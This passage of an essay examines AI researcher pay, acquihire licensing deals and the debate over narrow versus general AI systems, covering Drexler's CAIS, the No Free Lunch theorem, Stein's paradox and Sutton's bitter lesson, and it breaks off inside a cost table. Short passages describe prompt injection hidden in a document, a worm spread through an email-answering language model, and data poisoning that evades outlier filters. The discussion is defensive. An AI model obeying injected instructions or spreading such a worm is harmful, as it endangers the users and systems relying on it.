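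A professor who moves to a company with thousands of chips may do frontier work that was impossible at her university. But researchers who moved to companies wrote about 64% fewer papers a year. She also stops training students. If she would have trained one new PhD a year for another 20 years, the field could lose up to 20 researchers, unless the university finds someone else to teach them. High pay may therefore increase frontier research now and reduce it later. Some academics keep their university post and take a second job, and the share who do so rose from 9.9% to 11.5% after 2017.

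Most of industry's growth probably came from the field getting larger rather than from researchers leaving universities. *Attention and Money* counts about 7,500 AI researchers in American industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021. If industry employed half of all AI researchers in the earlier period and 60% in the later one, which is roughly consistent with the trend, the total doubled from 15,000 to 30,000. If industry's share had stayed at half, it would still have had 15,000 researchers in the later period, so the shift from universities would account for only 3,000 of the 10,500 it added.

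Over the same period, average pay in industry rose by about 30% after inflation, and the number of researchers grew by 140%, or nearly 5% for each 1% rise in pay. That ratio overstates the effect of pay, because students also chose AI when it began to work well, and universities expanded their courses. Even so, the number of researchers more than doubled while average pay stayed below $160,000 in 2015 dollars, so attracting most of them didn't take millions of dollars each.

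The people Meta was bidding for are a much smaller group. Their experience comes only from working on large training runs, and a $100 million offer does not add jobs on those runs. But Meta's campaign may have added some indirectly. Meta built another team that trains frontier models, which gave more people the chance to gain that experience, and some will take it to other companies.

The supply of new PhDs responds slowly to pay. An American doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years, so a student who read about Meta's offers in 2025 and started one in 2026 would finish in 2031 or 2032. By then labs may need quite different skills, or far fewer people, if AI systems have taken over more of the research.

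Scientists from neighbouring fields can arrive sooner. Jared Kaplan was a professor of theoretical physics before he co-founded Anthropic, and the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek. Both moved before the nine-figure offers of 2025. Such people are hard to count. *Attention and Money* classifies researchers by the field in which they have published most, so a physicist with 30 physics papers and five on AI does not count as an AI researcher. A quantitative trader who has published nothing does not appear. Pay probably matters more for the trader than for the physicist, because the trader, like the mathematician above, may have to give up several million dollars a year.

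Migration was a larger source. About 6,200 of the 10,500 researchers whom American industry added between the two periods were born abroad, including 2,300 in China and 1,200 in India. These figures are based on where people were born, not where they trained, so many may have first come as students. Higher American pay can bring a Chinese researcher to California, but her move adds to the number of researchers worldwide only if she would otherwise have left the field or had too little computing to do the same work. Visa rules also limit how many people can accept an offer, however large.

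All these figures end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the largest pay packages. They show what happened when top industry pay reached $1.9 million, but nobody has comparable evidence for pay 50 times as high.

### Ways to limit or redirect the bidding

A non-compete clause stops someone who resigns from joining a rival for a set time. In the earlier example, Laboratory B would pay up to $8 million for the researcher. Suppose $3 million of that is for her knowledge of A's current methods, which will be out of date in a year. If she has to wait a year, B will bid at most $5 million, and A can keep her for $5.5 million instead of $8.2 million. The clause doesn't change her reservation pay for frontier research, so A keeps $2.7 million of her rent and she is still willing to do the work.

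A non-compete clause wastes a year of research if the researcher leaves anyway. Fortune reported in June 2025 that some laboratories were holding researchers to such clauses and paying them to stay idle. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, does not let employers enforce non-competes against ordinary employees. British courts can enforce them within limits, which matters for DeepMind in London. Companies in California have to rely on gentler methods, such as shares that vest over four years or signing bonuses that staff must partly repay if they leave early.

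Large companies have also found a way to bid for a whole team. The buyer hires a start-up's founders and best researchers, then pays the start-up for a licence to its technology, so that its investors get some money back. The start-up continues to exist, but without most of the people who made it valuable. 虎嗅网 counts at least six of these deals in little more than two years, worth over $40 billion in total:

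- Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue, and hired nearly all its staff.
- Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence from Character.AI and the return of its two founders, including Noam Shazeer.
- Google DeepMind took on the core team of Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, for about $2.4 billion.
- Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence to Groq's chip designs.

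Amazon's deal with Adept and Meta's purchase of its share in Scale AI also belong on the list. Besides the people, these sums cover technology, compensation for investors and quick access to a team that already works together. Counting all $40 billion as pay would therefore greatly exaggerate what researchers cost.

The structure also let the buyers avoid the notice that American law requires before a large merger. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, announced a review of such deals in January 2026, and the Justice Department opened a case on Nvidia and Groq. Neither had reached a conclusion by early November. Regulators have good reason to look at the effect on pay. A start-up that loses its team stops bidding for researchers, so a deal that costs billions can lower what the buyer pays later recruits.

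Researchers hired through a licensing deal can still leave. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after returning, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October. Meta's arrangement with Virtue AI, a security start-up, ended even faster. Meta hired three of the start-up's founders in June to test and improve its safety measures, according to *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). By October 2 they had parted, and a Meta spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

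The prospect of such a deal makes founding a start-up more attractive, which may draw some researchers out of universities or safe jobs, but it makes joining one as an employee less attractive. Inflection's early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their money, while ordinary staff received almost nothing for their options. Engineers who know this may ask the next start-up for more cash instead of shares, and a new laboratory would then need more money from investors before it could compete for staff.

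## The case for narrow systems

A company that cannot afford frontier researchers, or does not want to bid for them, can still sell AI that does one job well. The narrow-systems claim is that such systems earn at least as much as general ones. Most people who have argued for this had no sales figures, and reasoned instead from engineering practice, economics and the theory of learning.

The forum user evelynciara gave four reasons in *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*. Most companies need only simple models. Each increase in a model's size brings a smaller gain. Nobody knows how to test a system that should be able to do anything. A company that sets out to build AGI gives up other profitable work.

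### When a bigger model is not worth the money

Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of its errors, falls as a power of its size. Each doubling in size cuts the loss by the same percentage, so each reduction is smaller than the last. Suppose the loss starts at 4 and each doubling removes 5% of it. The first doubling cuts the loss by 0.20. The eleventh cuts it by 0.12 and adds about 1,000 times as many parameters as the first did. Halving the initial loss would take a model roughly 12,000 times as large as the original.

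Small gains can still be worth a lot, as evelynciara pointed out in the same post. The best search engine may be 100 times as profitable as the second-best, so going from 97% to 98% accuracy could matter far more than going from 96% to 97%, if it puts a company ahead of its rivals. This is Rosen's superstar argument applied to products. Long jobs give another reason to pay for small gains. A program that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish 50 steps without a mistake only 22% of the time. That rises to 36% at 98% accuracy per step, and to 61% at 99%.

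However, winner-take-most markets favour better systems, not necessarily broader ones. If the system that reads contracts best wins most of that market, its developer has good reason to concentrate on contracts. These markets favour general systems only if breadth itself helps a product win, perhaps because customers like to bring all their requests to one place or because general training makes the system better at contracts.

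evelynciara argues from opportunity cost that most firms should hire people and buy technology that complements them. This assumes that people have a comparative advantage in planning, while machines have one in work such as analysing huge numbers of images. Planning now looks like a poor example of a human comparative advantage, since Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Even if most firms follow evelynciara's advice, a handful of developers can still build general AI and sell it to them.

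### Division of labour

Specialists have a good record outside computing. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made this point on a 2020 podcast, quoted in *Does generality pay?* (Eevee🔹, 2020). He said that a program that plays one Atari game well is easier to make than one that plays them all well. He saw the same pattern in biology, where larger organisms tend to have more specialised cells, and in economics, where workers' skills become more specialised as an economy grows more complex. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the classic economic example, Adam Smith's pin factory, which split pin-making into eighteen operations and produced far more pins as a result.

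But people specialise partly because they learn slowly and cannot copy what they know into someone else's head. A surgeon who also wanted to become a plumber would need years of training, and so would the next surgeon. A developer that has trained one model in both trades can copy it as often as it likes. The developer still has to run a model that carries knowledge most users never need, and one skill may interfere with the other, but neither problem is much like having to train a second surgeon.

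The comparison with cells has a different weakness. A liver cell has a narrow role, but it is part of an animal that can hunt, hide and find a mate. Biology therefore offers a precedent for specialised parts inside a general system, as well as for separate narrow systems.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also appeal to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that a weaker producer can still be useful to a stronger one by concentrating on the work where its disadvantage is smallest. Suppose that in an hour a general system can translate 100 documents or review 10 contracts, while a narrow system can translate 80 documents or review two contracts. The general system is better at both, but it gives up only 10 translations for each contract it reviews, while the narrow system gives up 40. The general system should therefore review contracts and leave the translating to the narrow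 one.

That reasoning works if each system has its own hardware. England could not move its workers into Portugal's vineyards, but a company can usually run either system on the same chip. It would then get the most from each chip by running the general system for both jobs. The narrow system is worth running only if it is better per chip at something, for instance if it can translate 300 documents an hour because it is so much smaller. That would be an ordinary advantage in cost and performance, which Ricardo's theory isn't needed to explain.

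In a comment on *Does generality pay?*, Garfinkel himself listed several reasons to favor general systems. One was a shortage of data. If there were a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, he wrote, the best way to make a sonnet writer would probably be to train it on sonnets alone. There are only 154, so developers do better to train on English in general first and then on the sonnets. A firm may also not know which tasks will come up, and may find it slow or expensive to commission a narrow system for each.

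His last consideration was coordination. Three people cooking a meal together have to agree on who does what and keep track of one another. That involves three pairs of people, while a job divided among 20 narrow systems could involve up to 190 pairs. Garfinkel thought automated research might eventually become good enough at producing and coordinating narrow systems to remove both problems, though he was unsure. He noted that the shortage of data is a reason to train broadly, but that a developer could still sell a narrow product at the end.

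### Small models made from large ones

In *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk* (2022), the forum user harsimony expected companies to keep improving large foundation models for some years, until they ran short of data. Well before then, customers would want smaller, faster models that were easier to audit, and companies would respond by distilling the large models into ones specialized for particular tasks. Because industries change slowly, harsimony expected these models to spread gradually and to gain autonomy as they did.

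If this is right, the narrow systems depend on the general ones and can improve in the same way only after somebody trains a better large model. The forecast therefore supports the view that many buyers will use narrow products, but it also gives developers a reason to keep funding general models.

Researchers can test how far narrow skills depend on broad training. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks to tell whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions of a long string of ones and zeros was odd or even. When trained on this task alone, none of 40 networks had learned it after two billion examples. When the researchers mixed in four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. These networks may have learned to combine the answers to the four easier tasks instead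 of dealing with all 16 positions at once.

This was an artificial task, chosen because its parts build neatly on one another. Michaud and colleagues say they don't know how strong the effect is in real work, and give self-driving cars as a case where developers can train a specialist system without a huge amount of text.

They also tried to cut a single skill out of a broader network by removing the neurons that mattered least to it. This often worked badly because different skills shared neurons, so removing enough to erase an unwanted skill could damage the wanted one. Extra training to concentrate the wanted skill in fewer neurons helped. In tests on handwritten digits and language models, cutting down a large network tended to produce better small models than distillation or training from scratch, though the researchers call this finding tentative.

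Several commenters on harsimony's post doubted that useful narrow systems would distract anyone from pursuing AGI. One replied that some laboratories were openly pursuing it and had found the money. Another thought that a laboratory might spend $100 million on AGI just for the prestige, but was much less likely to spend $1 billion if the $100 million models had failed to make money. Those models did find customers, and Anthropic now spends far more than $1 billion a quarter on computing.

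### Many services in place of one agent

The most developed alternative to a single general system is Comprehensive AI Services, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A service here is a bounded task that a system performs for somebody, such as translating a text, recognising a face or designing a spacecraft part.

Drexler claims that a large enough collection of services could do everything a general agent could, because one of the services would be developing new ones. If a shipping company wanted to forecast demand for spare parts and no suitable system existed, a development service would gather the company's requirements, propose a design, train and test a model, and then monitor its performance in use. The forecasting service would then be available to the next company with the same problem.

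Drexler suggests matching requests to services by representing each task as a point in a mathematical space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of that space, and the system matches a request to the service whose region contains it. A face recogniser would cover a small region, while the service that builds new services would cover a very large one but take longer to respond and need a fuller description of what the user wants.

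A service with a bounded task can still draw on very broad knowledge. A translation system that knows chemistry, history and engineering will make fewer mistakes with a chemistry manual, but its only task is still to translate text.

Drexler argues that nobody needs to put all these abilities into one agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. Customers want a car driven or a theorem proved, and such an agent would offer them no service that a collection of narrow systems could not. It would also be harder to build and control. In his scheme, the system that develops a product is separate from the product, so a translation program does not have to be able to improve itself.

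A reader can accept either claim without the other. For example, a chatbot that answers any question and then stops is general but has no lasting goals. A trading program that pursues profit for months without instructions is an agent with a very narrow job.

Only the claim about generality bears on what firms will fund, and it supports narrow systems less than it seems to. Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and he expects one of the services to provide a seamless interface to all the others. If generality is judged by what outside users can ask a system to do, a customer who can ask for anything through that interface is using a general system, even if a thousand narrow programs do the work. A company that paid for the whole collection would be paying for general AI. Drexler also thought that someone would probably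 build AGI agents anyway unless others prevented it, because so many people want to.

As evidence that specialisation comes naturally to AI, Drexler describes a 2017 translation model containing thousands of small networks that started with the same design. One component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of these networks, which specialised in different features of language during training. Because engineers trained everything together as one model, the model is an example of division of labour inside a system, much like the liver cell, rather than a market in separate services.

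Critics doubted that separate services would keep up with a unified system, and the economist Robin Hanson collected their objections in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expected services to come first, because they need less computing, but thought a single system would then overtake them at most tasks. He argued that in computer vision and language processing, models trained as one piece had already beaten systems assembled from separately designed parts. Another critic pointed out that many complex tasks do not split cleanly, and that if many services need the same abilities, it may be more efficient to merge them. Peter McCluskey suggested that if people had to divide the work of curing cancer into smaller goals and check each one, the cure might arrive hours or months later than from a single agent, and some people would not want to wait.

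Hanson was more sympathetic to Drexler. He compared the question to a firm's decision whether to make something or buy it. A firm tends to make what it has to coordinate closely with its other work, and to buy what it can easily describe in a contract. People have often predicted that these forces would leave a few giant firms in charge of everything, and have usually been wrong. Hanson thought Drexler's critics were making a similar mistake about software.

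The comparison suggests that separate services are most likely to survive where work can be divided up in advance. Translation is easy to buy separately because the buyer sends a text and gets a text back. Research is much harder to divide up because each result changes what the researcher wants to do next. Drexler wrote before large language models showed how much one model could do, and he later revised his account in light of them.

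### Testing and specification

Engineers normally write a set of tests for a program and run them all before each release. evelynciara observed that this is much easier for a system with a few tasks than for one meant to do any task. If the program that sorts contract clauses into types makes no mistakes on 3,000 clauses chosen at random from the contracts customers upload, its developer can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. Nobody can draw a random sample of everything people might ask a general assistant, so no number of passed tests supports the same kind of claim about it.

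Drexler adds that developers can test the parts of a divided system separately and reuse those that have proved reliable. They can also have several independent systems propose solutions and look for faults in one another's work.

A customer with one job can get some of these benefits from a general model. A hospital that wants summaries of doctors' letters can test the model on letters, whatever else it may know. Ease of testing is therefore a stronger reason to restrict what a product offers than to restrict what the underlying model has learned. These tests could still miss problems, because someone might hide an instruction in a letter that makes the model do something the hospital never tested.

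This kind of security is central to El-Mhamdi and colleagues' case. They recommend giving each part of a system only the access it needs. A model that answers questions should normally have no access to the internet, files or the webcam, so that an attacker who takes control of it can do little. They mention a demonstration in which researchers used a language model that answered emails to spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Narrow components are also easier for experts to study. Almost all modern software relies on the hash function SHA-256, which turns any file into a short code, and researchers have been able to examine it for decades because it does only that.

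El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that large models are harder to protect from poisoned training data. The usual defence is to discard contributions that look too unusual. If each honest contribution is a list of d numbers, and each number is off from its correct value by about 1, the whole list is about √d away from the correct one. That distance is 10 for a list of 100 numbers and 1,000 for a list of a million. The filter has to accept honest contributions that far away, so an attacker can move the same distance in a single harmful direction without standing out.

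However, this argument is about size, and a narrow system can be very large. A video recommender with trillions of parameters would have all the weaknesses that El-Mhamdi and colleagues attribute to large models. Their point about data is more relevant to generality. A general model needs very mixed training data, typically collected from all over the web, and harmful material is harder to find in a mixed collection than in a uniform one.

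Their other main argument is that a narrow task is easier to specify. A specification states exactly what a system should do and what it cannot do safely. With ordinary software, programmers can use a precise specification to catch some errors before release, and sometimes to prove that the program is correct. Developers can rarely do this for systems that learn from data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suspect that people call these systems' errors hallucinations rather than bugs because there is no specification to compare the output with.

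El-Mhamdi and colleagues see two limits to this. Some tasks would need an enormous specification. The EU's AI Act is 144 pages long and still far from a formal description that a computer could check. On other tasks, such as deciding which posts a social network should remove, people disagree about what the right result is. For these cases, they propose specifying who decides and how, as a constitution does for laws.

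But several of the tasks they call extremely hard to specify, including translation, email drafting and content recommendation, are narrow by their own definition. Restricting a system to one task therefore does not ensure that anyone can specify the task. Firms often turn to machine learning because they cannot write down the rules. Where a precise specification exists, people can also use it to check a general system's work. Programs that check code for certain kinds of error work the same way whether a person, a narrow model or a general model wrote the code.

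El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that a system can become too specialised. A tool that fits one setting perfectly may be useless when the setting changes. They call this hypertelia, a term borrowed from biology for organs that have grown so much that they hinder the animal, such as the antlers of some deer.

Much of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' case concerns harm to people other than the developer. When attackers broke into Microsoft's online email service in 2023, they put many customers at risk because so many organisations depended on the same connected systems. A developer that does not have to pay for such damage may ignore it. The developer also gains from offering everything in one place, since each product makes the others more useful. El-Mhamdi and colleagues list this among the standard reasons why software companies expand. Their arguments could therefore show that society would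 be better off with narrow systems without showing that firms will choose to build them.

Law or customers could close that gap by making general systems more expensive to sell or harder to insure. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act, after lobbying by developers of large models, ended up restricting some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom to operate on an eye than an eye surgeon has.

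### Limited resources

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv make a more theoretical case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They start from the fact that energy and computing are limited. If a developer spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks, each task gets less, and its share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. A developer that concentrates on a few tasks should therefore do better at them.

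No company has infinitely many tasks to cover. The argument also rests on the assumption that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others, which is often untrue. Suppose a firm wants AI to do 20 office tasks. Each separate system would need $90 million of training in language and general knowledge, plus $10 million of training in its own task. Twenty separate systems would cost $2 billion, while one system that learned the shared material once would cost $290 million. If the tasks had nothing in common and each needed only $10 million of training, one system would cost as much as 20, and any interference between tasks would make it the worse choice.

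Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. But they stress negative transfer, in which training on several tasks makes performance worse because the tasks need more capacity than the model has or require conflicting changes to its parameters. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and has to be measured.

Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic progress with a design and training data specific to that task. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict protein shapes as well as a specialised one. This is plausible, because the two tasks have very little in common. But they allow for an exception if the system develops specialised parts or sends each request to a suitable component, as many large models now do. With this exception,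 they predict only that the best system will be specialised in at least some of its parts, which is true of AlphaFold and could also be true of a general product.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the No Free Lunch theorem to support their argument. The best-known version in machine learning covers algorithms that learn from labelled examples and then label new ones. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible way of labelling the new examples is equally likely, all such algorithms have the same average accuracy. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that this average is 50% when there are two possible labels.

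For example, a spam filter that has learned from some old emails might have to judge three new ones. There are eight possible combinations of spam and genuine emails. Whatever the filter predicts, it will be right about all three emails in one combination, exactly two in three combinations, exactly one in another three, and none in the last. Its average across the eight is 1.5 correct out of three, the same as tossing a coin. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that for any situation in which a method succeeds, there is an inverse one in which it fails to the same degree.

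Another version, which involves no averaging, is that for every learning algorithm there is some task it will probably do badly but a different algorithm would do perfectly. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) extends this kind of result to learners that look for patterns in streams of ones and zeros. No learner succeeds on every learnable pattern, and in a precise sense each fails far more often than it succeeds.

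Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that no single algorithm is best for every problem, but it does not follow that AI should specialise. The averaged theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely, and in such a world nobody could learn anything. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. Under the theorem's assumption, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, so a specialist in forecasting its colour would do no better than anyone else.

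Real problems are much more regular than this. One measure of regularity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. If coin tosses determine a long string of ones and zeros, the chance that any program at least 20 digits shorter could produce it is at most about two in a million. Yet Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels in most of the real datasets they tried.

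Goldblum and colleagues also fed tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into networks designed for recognising images. The tables looked nothing like photographs, but the networks still found patterns in them. They concluded that real datasets from very different fields have simple structure in common, and that neural networks are generally biased towards simple structure. One kind of learner can therefore do well in many fields. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) had made a similar case on philosophical grounds, calling the world "massively structured".

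This objection doesn't apply to the version without averaging. However, that version concerns all learnable patterns, and a company only has to handle the ones its customers care about.

The theorem is also about learning algorithms, not the trained systems that companies sell, so it has no bearing on how many tasks one system should perform. A company can use the same algorithm to train the clause sorter and a general assistant. Replacing one algorithm with a library of specialised ones does not help either, because the library and the rule for choosing between them together make up another learning algorithm, to which the theorem applies in full. In practice, such a rule can work very well. Goldblum and colleagues found that such a rule could choose among many algorithms by testing them on data held back from training, with little loss of accuracy.

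None of this proves that a general system will beat a specialised one at its own task, since an algorithm can be good at thousands of tasks and still be second best at each. The argument from limited resources does not depend on the theorem. It is strongest for tasks such as protein folding, where a developer has plenty of specialised data and training on other tasks helps little.

### Specialising quickly as the goal

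Goldfeder and colleagues' goal is what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. It would specialise in whatever task it faced, unlike a fixed set of narrow programs, but would not be expected to be good at everything from the start. They would measure progress by how fast it learns something new.

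Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition most resembles that of François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. They object to his calling this "general" intelligence and to his view that developers should measure progress by comparing systems with people.

Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the word "general" because they think that people are not general either. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom they consider the best chess player in history, is bad at chess by a computer's standards. They say people seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are unable to learn. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. In Hassabis's view, a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable,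 given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. The two sides disagree much more about what to call an ability to learn many things than about whether it would be worth having.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* defines a system as narrow to the extent that people have to adapt it when its circumstances change, whether by retraining it or by rewriting its instructions. A system that needs 100 human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. By this standard, most foundation models are still fairly narrow, and a system that could teach itself any important task would be the least narrow.

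Goldfeder and colleagues don't settle which tasks count as useful, so it is unclear how ambitious their goal is. They mention economic value as one possible test. By that test, their system would have to learn to outperform people at all paid work, whereas OpenAI's definition of AGI requires this for only most of it.

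## The case for general systems

Broad training helps most where a task has little data of its own, as with the sonnet writer Ben Garfinkel described. Machine translation is a commercial example. Some languages have few translated texts, and systems translate these languages better after training on others as well.

Garfinkel also mentioned buyers who cannot predict what they will need. Suppose a firm can think of 200 office tasks, each with a 5% chance of coming up this year, and a narrow system for any one of them costs $20,000. Building all 200 in advance would cost $4 million, although the firm would probably use only about ten. A general system that handles them all would be far cheaper at $300,000. But if the firm waits and commissions narrow systems as the tasks arise, it will spend about $200,000. Uncertainty therefore favours the general system mainly when narrow ones take time to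 build and the work can't wait.

The 2020 forum post that prompted Garfinkel's list gave ease of use as another reason. A programmer who wanted a French translation from a specialised service had to call a particular function and specify the two languages. With GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, the programmer could ask in an ordinary sentence. This also worked for tasks that nobody had built a tool for, particularly if the user included a few examples.

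Being able to give instructions in plain language helps most when people have many small, varied jobs. A retailer that translates a million product descriptions writes the function call once, and may prefer a fixed format because it is easier to test. A plain-language interface could also pass requests to a collection of narrow systems, as Drexler proposed. Ease of use is therefore a reason to sell a general product, but that product need not be built from a single model.

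### Stein's paradox

Statistics offers a more surprising argument for learning many things together. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, introduces it with the average heights of people in the United States, Norway and Japan. The obvious estimate for each country is the average height in a sample of its people. For one country alone, no other method is at least as accurate whatever the true average is and more accurate in some cases. But in 1955, Charles Stein discovered that for three or more quantities, whatever their true values, a method that uses all the measurements together has a lower total squared error on average, even if the quantities are unrelated.

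Stein and Willard James later published a simple version. It takes k measurements, X₁ to Xₖ, whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give the formula for each estimate as

estimateᵢ = μᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(Xᵢ − μᵢ), where S = Σ(Xⱼ − μⱼ)²

Here μᵢ is a guess made before seeing the data. The formula usually pulls each measurement towards its guess, by an amount that depends on all the measurements.

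Suppose the measurements are 1, 2 and 3, and every guess is zero. Then S is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and the formula multiplies each measurement by 13/14, giving 0.93, 1.86 and 2.79. If the true values are 0, 2 and 2, the total squared error falls from 2 to 1.5, although the second estimate gets worse. If the true values are 2, 2 and 4, the total rises from 2 to about 2.6. The formula guarantees a lower total on average over many sets of measurements, whatever the true values are.

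This works because errors spread the measurements out. On average, S is larger by k than the same sum calculated from the true values, so the measurements tend to be further from the guesses than the true values are. Pulling the measurements back toward the guesses corrects for some of this.

The gain depends on how close the guesses are to the true values. For k quantities, the expected total error of the plain measurements is k. With the formula it is at most k − (k − 2)²/(k − 2 + D), where D is the total squared distance between the true values and the guesses. For 20 quantities, perfect guesses reduce the expected error from 20 to 2. If D is 18, the expected error is at most 11, and if D is 1,800, it is at most about 19.8.

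Efron and Morris tried a version of the method on 18 baseball players. They took each player's batting average (the share of official turns at bat that produced a hit) over his first 45 turns in the 1970 season, then moved all 18 averages towards the group's average to predict the rest of the season. This reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale where each early average had an error variance of about 1. The predictions improved for 15 players and got worse for three.

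One of the three was Roberto Clemente, who had hit 40% of the time. The method predicted 29%, and he went on to hit 34.6%. His record in earlier seasons showed that he was exceptionally good, but the formula did not use it. Efron and Morris warn that the expected error for a single quantity can rise to about k/4 times its usual level, or more than four times with 18 players. They limited how far the method could move any one estimate, which reduced this worst case from 4.60 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the overall reduction in error.

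The guarantee therefore covers only the total error, not the error on each quantity. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who discuss the paradox as an argument against their own position, do not make this clear. They begin their description with "for each subset" of the data and say that a general estimator will have a lower expected error than the specialised ones, which a reader could take to mean that every task improves. A hospital that buys software to read scans would gain nothing from a lower total error that came from better translation.

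They also state the result for any specialised estimator, but Stein compared pooling with taking each measurement at face value. A specialist may know more than the measurements show. For example, a scout who had followed Clemente for years could have made a better prediction than the formula without looking at the other 17 players.

Pooling unrelated quantities can also produce contradictory estimates. Vassend and colleagues describe adding the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the baseball figures. If 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign, the method pulls that figure down towards the overall average of about 27%. If someone records the same sample as 60% domestic, the method pulls the 60% down towards a similar average. Either choice lowers the expected total error, but the two estimates no longer add up to 100%. The theorem alone is therefore a weak reason to train one model on both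 protein shapes and legal contracts. Larger gains require tasks that resemble one another, or a good guess about each.

More data also makes pooling less useful. If the measurements of 1, 2 and 3 had come from samples 100 times as large, their errors would be a tenth as large. The measurements would then be 10, 20 and 30 in units of those errors, and the formula would pull them in by 0.07% instead of 7%. Similarly, in Garfinkel's example, a developer with a trillion sonnets would no longer need other English text.

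El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply to the argument from statistics that the theorem measures errors but not the computing needed for learning. Learning from everything may take far more resources than learning each subject separately, which is one reason scientists work in specialised communities. How much this matters for AI depends on how many tasks share the resources used for learning.

Their second reply is that the theorem assumes the data are safe to combine. Someone with access to both hospital and shopping records might identify a patient whom neither set would reveal alone, and adding random noise to protect privacy does not remove the risk entirely. Pooling also lets malicious contributors affect more people. On social networks, recommendation systems learn about each user from similar users, so people who run fake accounts can influence what billions of others see.

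The privacy problem is serious for hospitals and banks, but it doesn't require them to train a model from scratch. They can adapt a general model privately and keep their records out of shared training data. Poisoned data is harder to avoid this way, because any damage to the general model may carry over into the adapted one.

### The bitter lesson

Another argument for generality comes from the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that use more computing beat methods based on human knowledge of a subject. Building in such knowledge helps at first, but then progress slows. Meanwhile, computing becomes cheaper, and researchers who rely on search or learning overtake those who tried to write down what experts know.

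Suppose expert rules improve a team's program as much as quadrupling its computing power would. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a rival without the rules catches up in four years. If the rules also make it harder to use more computing power, the first team then falls behind.

Sutton's examples follow this pattern. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded about 20 years later, once developers combined large-scale search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers dropped hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes in favour of neural networks that learn from data.

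*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on AI and economics, extends Sutton's lesson to products. It argues that whenever someone announces a specialised system for medical diagnosis or legal reasoning that beats the leading general models, a new general model overtakes it a few months later. On this view, expecting specialised systems to last contradicts Sutton's lesson.

Sutton's examples cannot establish that, because they are all systems for narrow tasks. A program that only plays Go follows the lesson if it learns from millions of games instead of from expert advice. In his essay, "general" describes the method, not the range of tasks a system can do. The lesson counts against a narrow system whose advantage is handwritten rules, but not against one that has more relevant data or uses more computing power on its one task.

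A narrow product can also be worth building even if a general model soon replaces it. A tool that costs $5 million to build and then brings in $1 million a month after running costs has made a $7 million profit by the end of its first year. If a better general model appears then, the developer can stop selling the tool or rebuild it on the new model. Investors could lose money, though, if they paid for the company as though its lead would last ten years.

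### One model adapted to many tasks

The services Drexler described in 2019 could be narrow and still draw on broad knowledge, but he said little about where that knowledge would come from. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett addressed this in a 2023 post, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. Many readers, including Barnett, had pictured developers training a separate model from scratch for each task. He argued that this would be extremely wasteful once good performance required very large training runs, and that developers would instead train one foundation model and adapt it to each task at little extra cost.

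He illustrated the difference with invented figures. In one case, automating each task costs $1 trillion. In the other, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The table extends his figures to larger numbers of tasks.

| Tasks automated | Separate model for each task | One general model, adapted to each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
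| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
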